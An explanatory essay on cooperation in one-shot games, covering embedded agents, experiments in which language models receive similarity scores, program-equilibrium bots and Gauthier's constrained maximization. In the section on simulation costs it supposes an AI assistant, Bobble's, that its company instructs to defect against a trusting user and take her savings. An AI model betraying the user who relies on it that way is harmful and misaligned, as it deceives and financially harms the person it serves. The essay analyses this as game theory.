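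Dependency equilibrium permits cooperation but doesn't determine whether the players' choices are linked. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), Spohn regards dependency equilibria as rational as well as descriptive of how people behave. His defence allows for causal links between the players' decision processes.

### Predicting oneself and the other player together

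Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory of agents that work out these links for themselves. An ordinary learning agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to each action, and treats its own policy as separate from those surroundings. Their *embedded agents* also predict their own actions. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including how the agent itself decides. The agent assigns each hypothesis a weight, which it revises as it observes events, including its own actions.

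A simple example shows how this can lead to cooperation. Before choosing, Row assigns 40% probability to both players following a procedure that cooperates, 40% to both following one that defects, and 20% to each tossing a separate fair coin. Row therefore expects to cooperate half the time. The probability that both cooperate is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, so if Row cooperates, Column does too with probability 0.45/0.5 = 90%. If Row defects, Column cooperates with probability 0.05/0.5 = 10%. Row's expected payoff is 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting.

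Row needs neither a similarity score nor Column's source code here, because the link follows from its beliefs about both players. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that such links might be common because agents may share an origin, such as the same base model, or may have developed similar solutions to similar problems. Their idealised agents also favour simpler hypotheses. A universe in which two agents run similar programs takes less information to describe than one in which they run unrelated programs, so the agents expect some similarity from the start.

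Joint prediction doesn't automatically avoid the regress. Suppose each agent has a list of policies the other might follow and works out its best policy from that list. That policy may not be on the other agent's list. If the other agent adds it, that agent's beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. The first agent then has to update its list, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. To avoid this, the agents need a set of hypotheses that already includes the agents who reason with it.

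Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor, which they call the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, that can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. For ideal agents, this replaces the endless regress of "I predict that you predict" with a single set of beliefs that remains consistent when each agent takes the other into account. However, proving that such a predictor exists is much easier than building one that can answer before a deadline.

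The theory also defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to the others'. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is best given the true similarities between the agents. Agents whose initial hypotheses include the truth eventually come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they need further conditions to approach an embedded one. These results apply to a long series of interactions, whereas an agent in a one-shot game has only its initial beliefs and whatever it has learned elsewhere.

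Embedded agents therefore still predict the other player, although they don't have to know its choice before making their own. They need to know how likely it is to cooperate *if they cooperate* and how likely it is to cooperate *if they defect*. A player who uses a similarity score needs the same two probabilities, and the score saves work only if someone can estimate how closely the two players' choices match without first predicting each choice.

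## Experiments with people and language models told how similar they are

A similarity score gives a player a reason to cooperate only if it carries information about how the other player will act. To test whether people and language models treat the score as information, experimenters can tell the same player different scores, change where a score supposedly came from, or make it meaningless, and see which changes affect the player's choice. A player who responds to evidence should ignore a meaningless score, so if such a score still leads the player to cooperate, the player is responding to the label rather than to evidence.

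### People and strangers

Strangers in a one-shot game have to guess how similar they are from what they can see of each other. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Delaware thesis, discusses the theory of subjective expected relative similarity, which Fischer proposed in 2009. In that theory, a player should cooperate if their estimate of the chance of a match is above a threshold that depends on the payoffs. For example, someone who puts that chance at 70% should cooperate in the standard game, where the threshold is 2/3, but defect if the gift is 2, which raises the threshold to 3/4.

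The first study in the thesis used 125 photographs of faces. A face can change a player's guess about a stranger even if it contains no information about the stranger's choice, so this kind of experiment can show that perceived similarity affects cooperation without showing that the perception is accurate. The decision to cooperate may also come first and lead people to conclude that their partner is like them.

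Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) provide independent evidence on payoffs. They had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, using four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff rose. Fischer's theory predicts this, because a higher payoff lowers the similarity threshold for cooperating. In the standard game, raising the payoff from 3 to 3.5 would lower the threshold from 67% to 62%. But the same change would halve the gain from defecting against a cooperator, so people with a mild dislike of cheating would also cooperate more.

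The players expected more cooperation from others when cooperating paid more, and so did people who only predicted what others would do. The predictors made no choice of their own that they could treat as evidence, so people can form these expectations without projecting their own decision onto a stranger.

People also respond to irrelevant similarities. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Burger and colleagues in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

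### Nine models and a stated score

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a gift of 2. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, for how similarly it and the other agent reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told it that the other agent could see this score. The two actions had neutral names. Each model answered ten times at each score, giving a probability for each action.

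The prompt had to explain "similar" because an earlier version, which gave only the percentage by which the model was similar to its opponent, led to inconsistent readings. Some answers were based on reading the percentage as a general resemblance, and others on reading it as the chance that the model's answer and its opponent's were correlated or came from the same probability distribution.

Without any mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of them. Once the prompt included a score, the models behaved very differently from each other:

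| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | From 0% to 100%, in a sharp switch |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | From 0% to 100%, over several scores |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | From 0% to 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then back to 0% |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | 0% at every score |
| **GPT-4o** | A mixture at every score, with a slow rise |

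The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The intermediate rates are rough because there were only ten answers per score. If each answer was a definite choice, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Claude Haiku's fall from 70% to zero is still too large to attribute to chance.

Claude Haiku's sample answers suggest why cooperation fell. At 80%, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and it cooperated. At 100%, it reasoned that defecting strictly dominates, that an identical reasoner must notice this too, and that both would therefore defect. This is the weak step in Hofstadter's argument. A higher similarity score only makes mutual defection look more certain. GPT 5.4 mini gave the same argument from dominance.

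### What the models took the score to mean

With a gift of 2, a player should cooperate when the similarity score is above 50% under the independent reading, or above 75% under the opposite reading. A switch somewhere between 60% and 80% could fit either reading. Kundu and colleagues also ran the experiment with larger gifts, for which the two thresholds are very different.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Threshold, independent reading | Threshold, opposite reading |
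|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 75% |
| **5** | 20% | 60% |
| **10** | 10% | 55% |

With the two larger gifts, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma were already close to full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. They should have defected at those scores on the opposite reading, so their behaviour fits the independent reading much better. Individual answers didn't always follow the independent reading, however. Claude Haiku's figures of 1.6 and 1.4 come from the opposite reading, since defecting is worth only 1 on the independent reading.

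More reasoning made the switch from defecting to cooperating sharper. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini defected below 50% and cooperated above it, as the similarity equilibrium predicts. At exactly 50%, where the two actions are worth the same, Kimi cooperated in one answer because that made mutual cooperation attainable and defected in another because defecting had the higher minimum payoff.

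Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 had no clear effect, as the theory predicts, because the threshold stays the same. The size of the payoffs may matter more in other settings. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with no payoff above 1, five models cooperated more when instructed to act selfishly than when instructed to act cooperatively. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. Kundu and colleagues didn't test payoffs as small as those.

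Another language model searched the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Written reasoning can misdescribe what produced an answer, but how these models responded to larger gifts also suggests that they cooperated because they expected to gain.

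### The same score in other words and other games

"70% similar" and "30% different" give a player the same information. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved much the same under either wording. When the prompt described differences, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected. For Gemma and Claude Haiku, changing the wording affected behavior more than most changes in the percentage did.

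In another condition, the researchers told the models that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some of these games, but defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Cooperating could be justified by guessing that the missing score was probably high, but nothing in the prompt supported that guess.

Three-player games were harder for the models. In the public goods game, where players contribute to a common pool, the threshold is also 50%, but only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% upward. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed. The low chance that both other players will contribute might explain the low rates, but it doesn't justify refusing to contribute above the threshold.

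In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can give way or go straight. If both go straight, each loses 10. Without a similarity score, most models gave way about 90% of the time, as in the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium. At a score of 0%, Gemma always went straight, so two copies of Gemma that each received this score would crash. Its reasoning was that a completely different driver wouldn't choose the same action. This takes 0% to mean that the other player does the opposite, rather than that the two choices are unconnected.

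### Scores from coins and dice

Kundu and colleagues then repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma, this time telling the model where each similarity score came from. Seven sources were published tests, covering expert knowledge, decision theory, utilitarian judgements, moral choices, daily dilemmas, personality and everyday interests. An eighth compared how the two agents played the similarity experiment. The last two were controls, in which an outside process tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent, regardless of the agent's answers, and compared the two sequences. The prompt explained the procedure and asked the model to think hard about how important the source was. The researchers chose the scores themselves so that they could vary them freely.

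The source of the similarity score made surprisingly little difference. A questionnaire about how much the agents would enjoy driving a bus had nearly the same effect as questions about Newcomb's problem. Claude Haiku changed the most. Whichever test the prompt named, its cooperation rose steadily with the score and no longer collapsed at the highest scores.

Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated even when the score came from coins or dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%, one about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Two fair coins agree on 100 tosses in a row about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a model might suspect that the coins were rigged, but even rigged coins would give no information about how the other agent makes decisions.

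A score's label alone could influence Gemini and Claude Haiku, though they may still have used some scores correctly. Gemini applied a sensible calculation to the score but didn't check whether the score was appropriate for that calculation.

### What measured scores produced

To see what would happen with real scores, Kundu and colleagues measured the similarity of Gemini, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemma on four of the tests. They counted matching answers and also had the models rate each other's answers and reasoning. When rating, a model wasn't shown its own answers to the test or told that its rating would matter later.

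Apart from the low counts on the expert test, the scores were between 62% and 99%. The counts depended mainly on the test, while the ratings depended mainly on which model gave them and less on the model being judged. Raters gave lower ratings when they saw only the answers, especially on the personality test, but the ratings changed little when they saw only the reasoning. Models can evidently give similar explanations for different decisions.

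The five models then played each other, and each saw only the score. With a gift of 2, the average payoff equals 1 plus the share of cooperative choices, so an average of 1.43 means the models cooperated 43% of the time.

| Test | Matching answers | Rating from answers and reasoning | Rating from answers only | Rating from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision theory** | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
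| **Personality** | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| **Moral choices** | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| **Expert knowledge** | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

The same models played in every case, so their actual similarity stayed the same and only the numbers they were told changed. On the expert test, replacing a count of matching answers with the models' own ratings raised cooperation from 2% to 62%.

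High scores also did not predict who would cooperate. When the researchers had simply told the models a score of 80% or more, Gemini always cooperated and GPT 5.4 mini always defected, so their choices never matched. Yet every pair scored 62% or higher when similarity was measured by counting matching answers on the tests of personality, morality and decision theory. A score from the similarity experiment would have shown the difference, because it compares how likely two models are to cooperate at each stated score. The researchers left that measure out of these games to limit costs.

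The highest average in the table is also compatible with exploitation. Suppose each of the five models plays all five, including its own copy. If GPT 5.4 mini always defected and the other four always cooperated, GPT 5.4 mini would average 2.6 and the others 1.6, for an overall average of exactly 1.80. A high average payoff can therefore come from accepting a defector as similar.

### Similarity beside repetition, mediators and contracts

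Kundu and colleagues compare their results with four other ways of supporting cooperation that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested on six language models.

- With *repetition*, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and can see what happened in the last three.
- With *reputation*, players change partners each round and see each new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
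- With a *mediator*, players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
- With a *contract*, players agree on payments that depend on their actions, so a defector might have to compensate a cooperator.

The models proposed designs for mediators and contracts and voted on which one to use. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four approaches can make cooperation an equilibrium, but the models used some of them much better than others. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, averaged over four games. The last column gives this share after the researchers let models with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps.

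| Method | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 23% | Not calculated |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | Not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Matching answers on the personality and moral tests achieved 71% and 73%, slightly more than mediators. The best of the models' own ratings achieved 80%, the same as contracts. But the comparison favours similarity scores, because their figures come only from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the easiest of the four games for the models in *CoopEval*. The two studies also used different models.

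The similarity experiments also didn't test selection. A defector can lose later cooperation under repetition, the mediator's help under mediation, or money under a contract, but a similarity score based on exam answers doesn't fall when a model defects in the game. In a group of four unconditional cooperators and one defector, the defector earns 1 more against each opponent than it would by cooperating, so selection would spread defection. The rise to almost full cooperation in the last column therefore gives no reason to expect the same from exam-based similarity scores.

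### A name instead of a score

A model might treat its own name as a sign of similarity. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with four models in a 20-round public goods game. Each player received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a pool, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. The researchers told each model either that it faced another AI agent or that it faced a model with its own name. In the first two studies, the claim about the name was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

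In the two-player game, each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player. If the other player contributes the same amount, each player gets back 1.6 points for every point they contributed. A selfish player who expects a copy of itself to make the same choice should therefore contribute everything.

In the first study, when both players were instructed to maximise their own payoff, each model contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round if it was told it was playing itself, which fits the argument. But when both were instructed to put collective welfare first, each model contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less if it was told this. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have become wary of defection.

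Sonnet 4's responses had sometimes mentioned the constant reminders of the rules and of its opponent's name. In the second study, the researchers therefore reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning. In the same two conditions, the average differences were at most about 0.6 points, and some changed direction. The third study used four real copies of each model. Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points *more* when it was told the others' name, while GPT-4o showed no significant effect.

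Repeated play complicates these results, because the players could also respond to each other's earlier contributions. But in the first study, three of the four models already showed gaps of 2 to 3 points in the opening round. The name affected the models, but the direction of the effect depended largely on the rest of the prompt.

One explanation is that a name matters only when it suggests that the players' decisions will match. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated identity from correlation in experiments with seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's decisions correlated with their own. This is evidence against the models simply favouring their own kind. It doesn't show whether a model would question a false claim of correlation,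 but the coin experiment suggests that some wouldn't.

Za and colleagues also found that an instruction to be rational moved different models in opposite directions, as one would expect if some models treated rationality as choosing the dominant action and others treated it as including superrational reasoning. A simple forecasting method based on 5 to 10 trial scenarios explained about half of the variation in the models' other choices, so a designer could learn something about a particular model before relying on it.

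### When copies need to act differently

Telling language models that they are playing against copies of themselves helps most when the best outcome has everyone doing the same thing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models only that the other players were running the same model. Copies of each model played one-shot games without communicating. The researchers scored each result on a scale where −1 was the worst joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 the best joint outcome.

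Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and a game in which the players want to make the same choice but prefer different outcomes. Most of the other eleven models, which were smaller and had downloadable weights, scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

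Those middling scores are weak evidence of reasoning about copies. In the standard game, the score equals the average probability of cooperating, so two players who each choose by coin toss get 0.5. The Nash baseline doesn't show what a model would have done against a stranger. *CoopEval* found that GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games without any information about similarity.

The results reversed when the players had to choose different actions. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they match. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, both toss independent coins and succeed half the time, which scores 0. A negative score means that the copies did worse than this because they favoured the same action. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. Knowing that they were alike gave the copies no way to decide which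 of them should take which action.

Games with more agents were even harder for the models. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the eleven smaller models in teams, with four to six agents per game. When each agent had two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B still beat the Nash baseline in most types of game. With three actions, nearly every model did worse than the baseline in nearly every type. Model size didn't predict success, and the researchers suspect that training matters more.

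### Similarity inferred from play

Agents can also infer from a partner's behaviour whether it is similar to them. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents, built on foundation models, consistently settled into stable cooperation when they planned optimally in simple social dilemmas. The paper explains this with the theory of embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues had developed a year earlier.

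According to Kundu and colleagues, some agents saw the complete history of their games with each other, while others saw how each had played against the same computer-controlled opponents. The second kind of record gives better evidence for the theory, because cooperation between players who have met before could also come from ordinary reciprocity.

Either record is more relevant than a set of exam answers, since it shows how the other agent behaves in a game. But it also brings the agent closer to predicting its partner in the usual way, because an agent that can read a long record can work out its partner's habits without comparing them to its own. Kundu and colleagues gave their models only a number to rule this out.

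### More capable models and evidential reasoning

How a model responds to similarity may also depend on its general ability. In 2025, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test whether a model can work out what a decision theory implies, while others ask for its own view, for example on whether to cooperate with an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

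If the trend continues, accurate evidence of similarity should persuade more models to cooperate. The nine-model experiment can't confirm this, because Kundu and colleagues mostly chose cheaper models over each developer's strongest to save money. A model that prefers evidential reasoning can also still judge evidence poorly. With more reasoning, Gemini switched to cooperation at almost exactly the calculated point, but it also treated coin tosses as a reason to cooperate.

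## What is lost and gained by matching instead of predicting

Two exact-match programs cooperate with each other, and so do two grounded FairBots. They differ in how they do against everyone else. In the standard game, with ε = 0.01, the program in each row gets these average payoffs:

| Program submitted | Against exact match | Against grounded FairBot | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
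|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | 3 | 1.03 | 4 | 1 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1.03 | 4 | 1 |

A grounded FairBot correctly predicts that an exact-match program will defect against it, but gains nothing from the prediction. The exact-match program defects because the two programs' texts differ, whether or not FairBot would cooperate, so FairBot can only defect in return.

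The rows for exact match and "always defect" differ only in the first column. Against these four programs, exact match therefore never does worse than "always defect", and it gets 2 more against a copy of itself. Like "always defect", it exploits unconditional cooperators. FairBot cooperates with them and gets 1 less.

Which program does better depends on the population. Suppose 40% of players use the same exact-match text, 40% use grounded FairBots, 10% always cooperate, and 10% always defect. The exact-match players get an average payoff of 2.11, and the FairBots get about 2. If the exact-match players are instead split evenly among ten different texts, their average falls to 1.39. The FairBots' average stays the same because they don't need to share a text to cooperate.

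FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which can eventually leave a population of FairBots open to invasion by defectors. In such a population, an unconditional cooperator gets 3, the same as a FairBot, so nothing stops unconditional cooperators from becoming more common. Once they make up about two-thirds of the population, a newcomer who always defects does better than the FairBots. Danielson had this danger in mind when he defended exploiting unconditional cooperators. In a population of exact-match programs, unconditional cooperators get 0 and die out.

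### How accurate recognition has to be

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asked which disposition a self-interested person should adopt. A straightforward maximizer always defects in the standard game, while a constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) sets out Gauthier's argument for the case where everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A constrained maximizer then gets 3 when she plays another constrained maximizer and 1 when she plays anyone else, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1 against everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* treats the choice of disposition as a game in which constrained maximization never does worse than straightforward maximization and sometimes does better. Exact match has the same advantage over "always defect" in the table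 above.

Gauthier also made an argument for "translucent" people, whose dispositions others can read only imperfectly. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and assume everyone else defects. Let p be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a defector for a cooperator. Everyone gets at least 1 if nobody cooperates, so we only need to count gains and losses relative to 1.

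1. A conditional cooperator meets another with probability r. With probability p they recognise each other and each gains G − 1. On average this adds rp(G − 1).
2. A conditional cooperator meets a defector with probability 1 − r and accepts it with probability q, which costs her 1. On average she loses (1 − r)q.
3. A defector meets a conditional cooperator with probability r. With probability q the defector is accepted and gains G, an average of rqG.
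4. Conditional cooperation does better if rp(G − 1) − (1 − r)q is greater than rqG. Dividing by rq(G − 1) and rearranging gives

p/q > [G + (1 − r)/r]/(G − 1).

In the standard game, the condition becomes harder to meet as cooperators become rarer:

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed | If p is 90%, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly 100%** | 1.5 | 60% |
| **50%** | 2 | 45% |
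| **25%** | 3 | 30% |
| **10%** | 6 | 15% |
| **1%** | 51 | 1.8% |

An exact-match program never accepts a defector, so q is 0 and any chance of meeting a copy is enough for it to do better than defectors. The benefit may be small. If half the population are exact-match programs, evenly divided between ten texts, their average payoff is 1.1, compared with 1 for defectors. If the programs test for a marker that every defector can forge, p and q are equal, and their ratio of 1 is too low for any gift and any population. For grounded FairBots with ε = 0.01, p is 1 and q is 0.01, so they do better than defectors as long as they make up more than 1/198 of the population.

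In this calculation, two conditional cooperators who fail to recognise each other both defect. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) extends Gauthier's argument to include accidental exploitation, which could happen, for example, if only one of two willing cooperators recognises the other. In the standard game, such accidents are less harmful on average than mutual defection, because the two players get 4 and 0, an average of 2, instead of 1 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the average of exploiting and being exploited is always above the payoff from mutual defection in exchanges like Bill and Rose's swap of caps, but not in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

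The same entry describes an optional Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either player can refuse to play. Suppose a refusal gives both players 2, and everyone refuses where they would otherwise have expected mutual defection. A player now gains only 1 by recognising a partner and loses 2 by accepting a defector. The required ratio rises from 2 to 4 when half the population are conditional cooperators, and from 6 to 20 when a tenth are. The option to refuse makes accurate recognition more important, because players have more to lose by trusting a defector.

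### Doubts about reading dispositions

Some of Gauthier's critics doubt that people can reliably recognise who has adopted a cooperative disposition. Experimental results conflict. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had students talk in groups of three and then play unannounced one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in pairs. The students guessed how the others had played, and two further groups guessed after watching the conversations on video. Only the viewers who hadn't been told about the game in advance came close to beating chance. But *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* reports that people can predict the cooperativeness of most strangers from very little information.

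Even if people do beat chance, they may not beat it by enough. Someone who trusts 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors judges better than chance, but the ratio is only 1.5, which in the standard game is too low for any population that contains defectors.

Better judgement may also take effort. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* summarises a model by the economist Robert Frank in which a society has more defectors when detecting people's character takes more effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to judge than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public.

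Even if each player could see the other's disposition perfectly, a logical problem would remain. Mintoff points out that if a constrained maximizer cooperates exactly when she expects the other person to, two of them can know this about each other and still not know what either will do. Each one's choice depends on the other's, as it would if both were copying each other. Defining a constrained maximizer instead as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers and nobody else is circular, since nobody can apply the definition without already knowing who the constrained maximizers are.

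Mintoff describes a solution proposed by the philosopher Richmond Campbell. A constrained maximizer has some property R and cooperates if and only if the other person also has R. Exact-match programs fit this pattern, where R is having a particular text. A computer can check for that text without a definition of constrained maximization, and no defector can have the text.

People have no such text. Campbell suggested that R could be a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. That is easier to observe, but like a code word, it would not guarantee cooperation, because someone could return cooperation when moving second and still defect when both players move at once.

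Another objection concerns r. Mintoff explains that Gauthier treats other people's dispositions as fixed when a person chooses her own, even though Gauthier insists that people choosing actions must take account of each other's choices. Franssen concludes that the argument applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. He argues that two rational actors would choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

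If r can change, the outcome depends on where it starts. Suppose p/q is 3 and more successful dispositions spread. Conditional cooperators do better than defectors and become more common if they start above 25% of the population, but die out if they start below that. Gauthier's condition determines which disposition is better for a newcomer to an existing population, but not which population will develop.

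According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, most game theorists reply instead that if people can choose how they will deliberate, that choice is itself a move in a larger game, and ordinary theory applies to it. Ken Binmore, who inspired Howard's program, argued this in 1994. The program game is a larger game of this kind, and it commits players to the programs they submit. Gauthier needed people to keep to their dispositions without such a commitment.

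### When prediction is worth its cost

Suppose a predictor never accepts a defector, but each prediction costs k, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Let p′ be the chance that the predictor and a conditional cooperator accept each other. The predictor averages 1 + rp′(G − 1) − k. An exact-match program that finds a copy among the conditional cooperators with probability p averages 1 + rp(G − 1). Prediction is therefore the better choice if

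r(p′ − p)(G − 1) > k.

In the standard game, for example, prediction is worth up to 0.8 per game if half the population are conditional cooperators, p is 10% and p′ is 90%. If only a tenth are conditional cooperators, it is worth up to 0.16, because most predictions only confirm that the opponent is a defector. If all conditional cooperators share the same text, prediction is worth nothing.

Matching does better relative to predicting when the population includes unconditional cooperators. If they replace some of the defectors and make up a share c of the population, the exact-match program gains an extra c by exploiting them. The left side of the condition must then exceed k + c, unless the predictor also exploits them, as PrudentBot does.

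The value of p′ depends on how other players decide, because a predictor can't cooperate with a player that rejects it. Suppose half the population always defects, the other half are either predictors or exact-match programs that share one text, and predicting reduces a player's payoff by 0.2. Predictors then do better than exact-match programs only if they make up more than 60% of the non-defecting half. If the exact-match programs are evenly split between ten texts, that threshold falls to about 27%. A population that has settled on one text may therefore keep it even if every player has the resources to predict.

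The cost of prediction can also change how the other player behaves. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is deciding whether to trust an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If she trusts it and Bobble has told it to defect, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank.

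If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, then in the better equilibrium Bobble makes it defect 7% of the time. Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without checking.

- Simulating saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, an average of $7,000, which is exactly what it costs.
- Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. Defecting brings $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average.
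- Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000.

If the price fell to $2,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but Bobble would defect only 2% of the time. Simulation is accurate here, but Alice still sometimes accepts a defector because she doesn't always pay to simulate. If the price rose above $20,000, she wouldn't simulate at all.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who simulates the other then chooses the best reply to the action they see. Simulation would then be worthless in the standard game, where defecting is the best reply to either action. The grounded FairBot can use simulation there only because its author has committed it to cooperate when it sees the other player cooperate.

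The ability to simulate can harm the player who has it. In another of their games, Column's best action is L, whatever Row does, and Row's best reply gives Row 2 and Column 1. If Row always simulates Column first, Column can choose R instead, knowing that Row will see this and adapt. Row then gets 1 and Column gets 2. In some games simulation harms both players, because they can cooperate only if the simulated player has some privacy. A trusted mediator who reports only whether two programs match would reveal much less than simulation does.

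### Players in different positions

In the standard game, both players receive the same gift when the other cooperates. Similarity is a weaker guide when the gifts differ. Suppose Column's cooperation gives Row 3, but Row's cooperation gives Column only 1.25. The evidential threshold is 1 divided by the gift a player receives, so it is 1/3 for Row and 4/5 for Column. On the independent reading, if both learn that they are 60% similar, Row should cooperate and Column should defect. They reason in the same way but reach different answers, so the similarity score is misleading in this game.

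Grounded FairBots don't have this problem. The upper limit on ε is 2/3 for Row and 1/5 for Column, so ε = 0.01 works for both. Exact-match programs also work, since Column would get 1 instead of 1.25 if it submitted anything else.

Sometimes only one player has a reason to exploit the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one such game a common knowledge Prisoner's Dilemma. In it, Column gets 3 from mutual cooperation but only 2 from defecting against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are as in the standard game. Column would rather cooperate if Row did, but knows that Row will defect and so defects too.

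Prediction solves this game with very little computation. Row submits "always cooperate" and Column submits the plain copier. The copier runs Row's program once, and Row's program runs nothing, so there is no regress. If Row switched to defecting, Column's program would do the same and Row would get 1. Column would get 2 instead of 3 by switching to defection. The two programs have almost nothing in common, so a similarity test would have rejected the pair.

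### Games that reward different actions

Copies do badly when they need to act differently, as the experiments with language models showed. Predicting the other player doesn't automatically help. Suppose two players each get 1 if one chooses A and the other chooses B, and nothing otherwise. A grounded program could choose A with probability 0.01, and otherwise run its opponent and do the opposite. When two of these programs meet, each chooses A about half the time. Their chains of simulations are independent, so they choose different actions in only about half of their games, as they would by tossing coins. If the programs share their random numbers, both chains stop at the same depth and the players always choose the same action.

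An exact-match program can use Tennenholtz's MYINDEX keyword to solve the problem. If the programs match, player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. Two players can also succeed if one always chooses A and the other predicts this and chooses B, but someone has to decide which player takes which role.

Some Prisoner's Dilemmas also reward players for acting differently from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a dilemma impure if both players can do better than mutual cooperation by choosing at random. For example, if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 8 and the others stay the same, mutual cooperation still gives each player 3. The players average 3.25 if each independently cooperates 75% of the time, and 4 if a fair coin decides which one cooperates and which one defects. Two plain FairBots get 3 each. An exact-match program can carry out the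 75% plan, because its author can write in any plan for it to follow when it finds a match.

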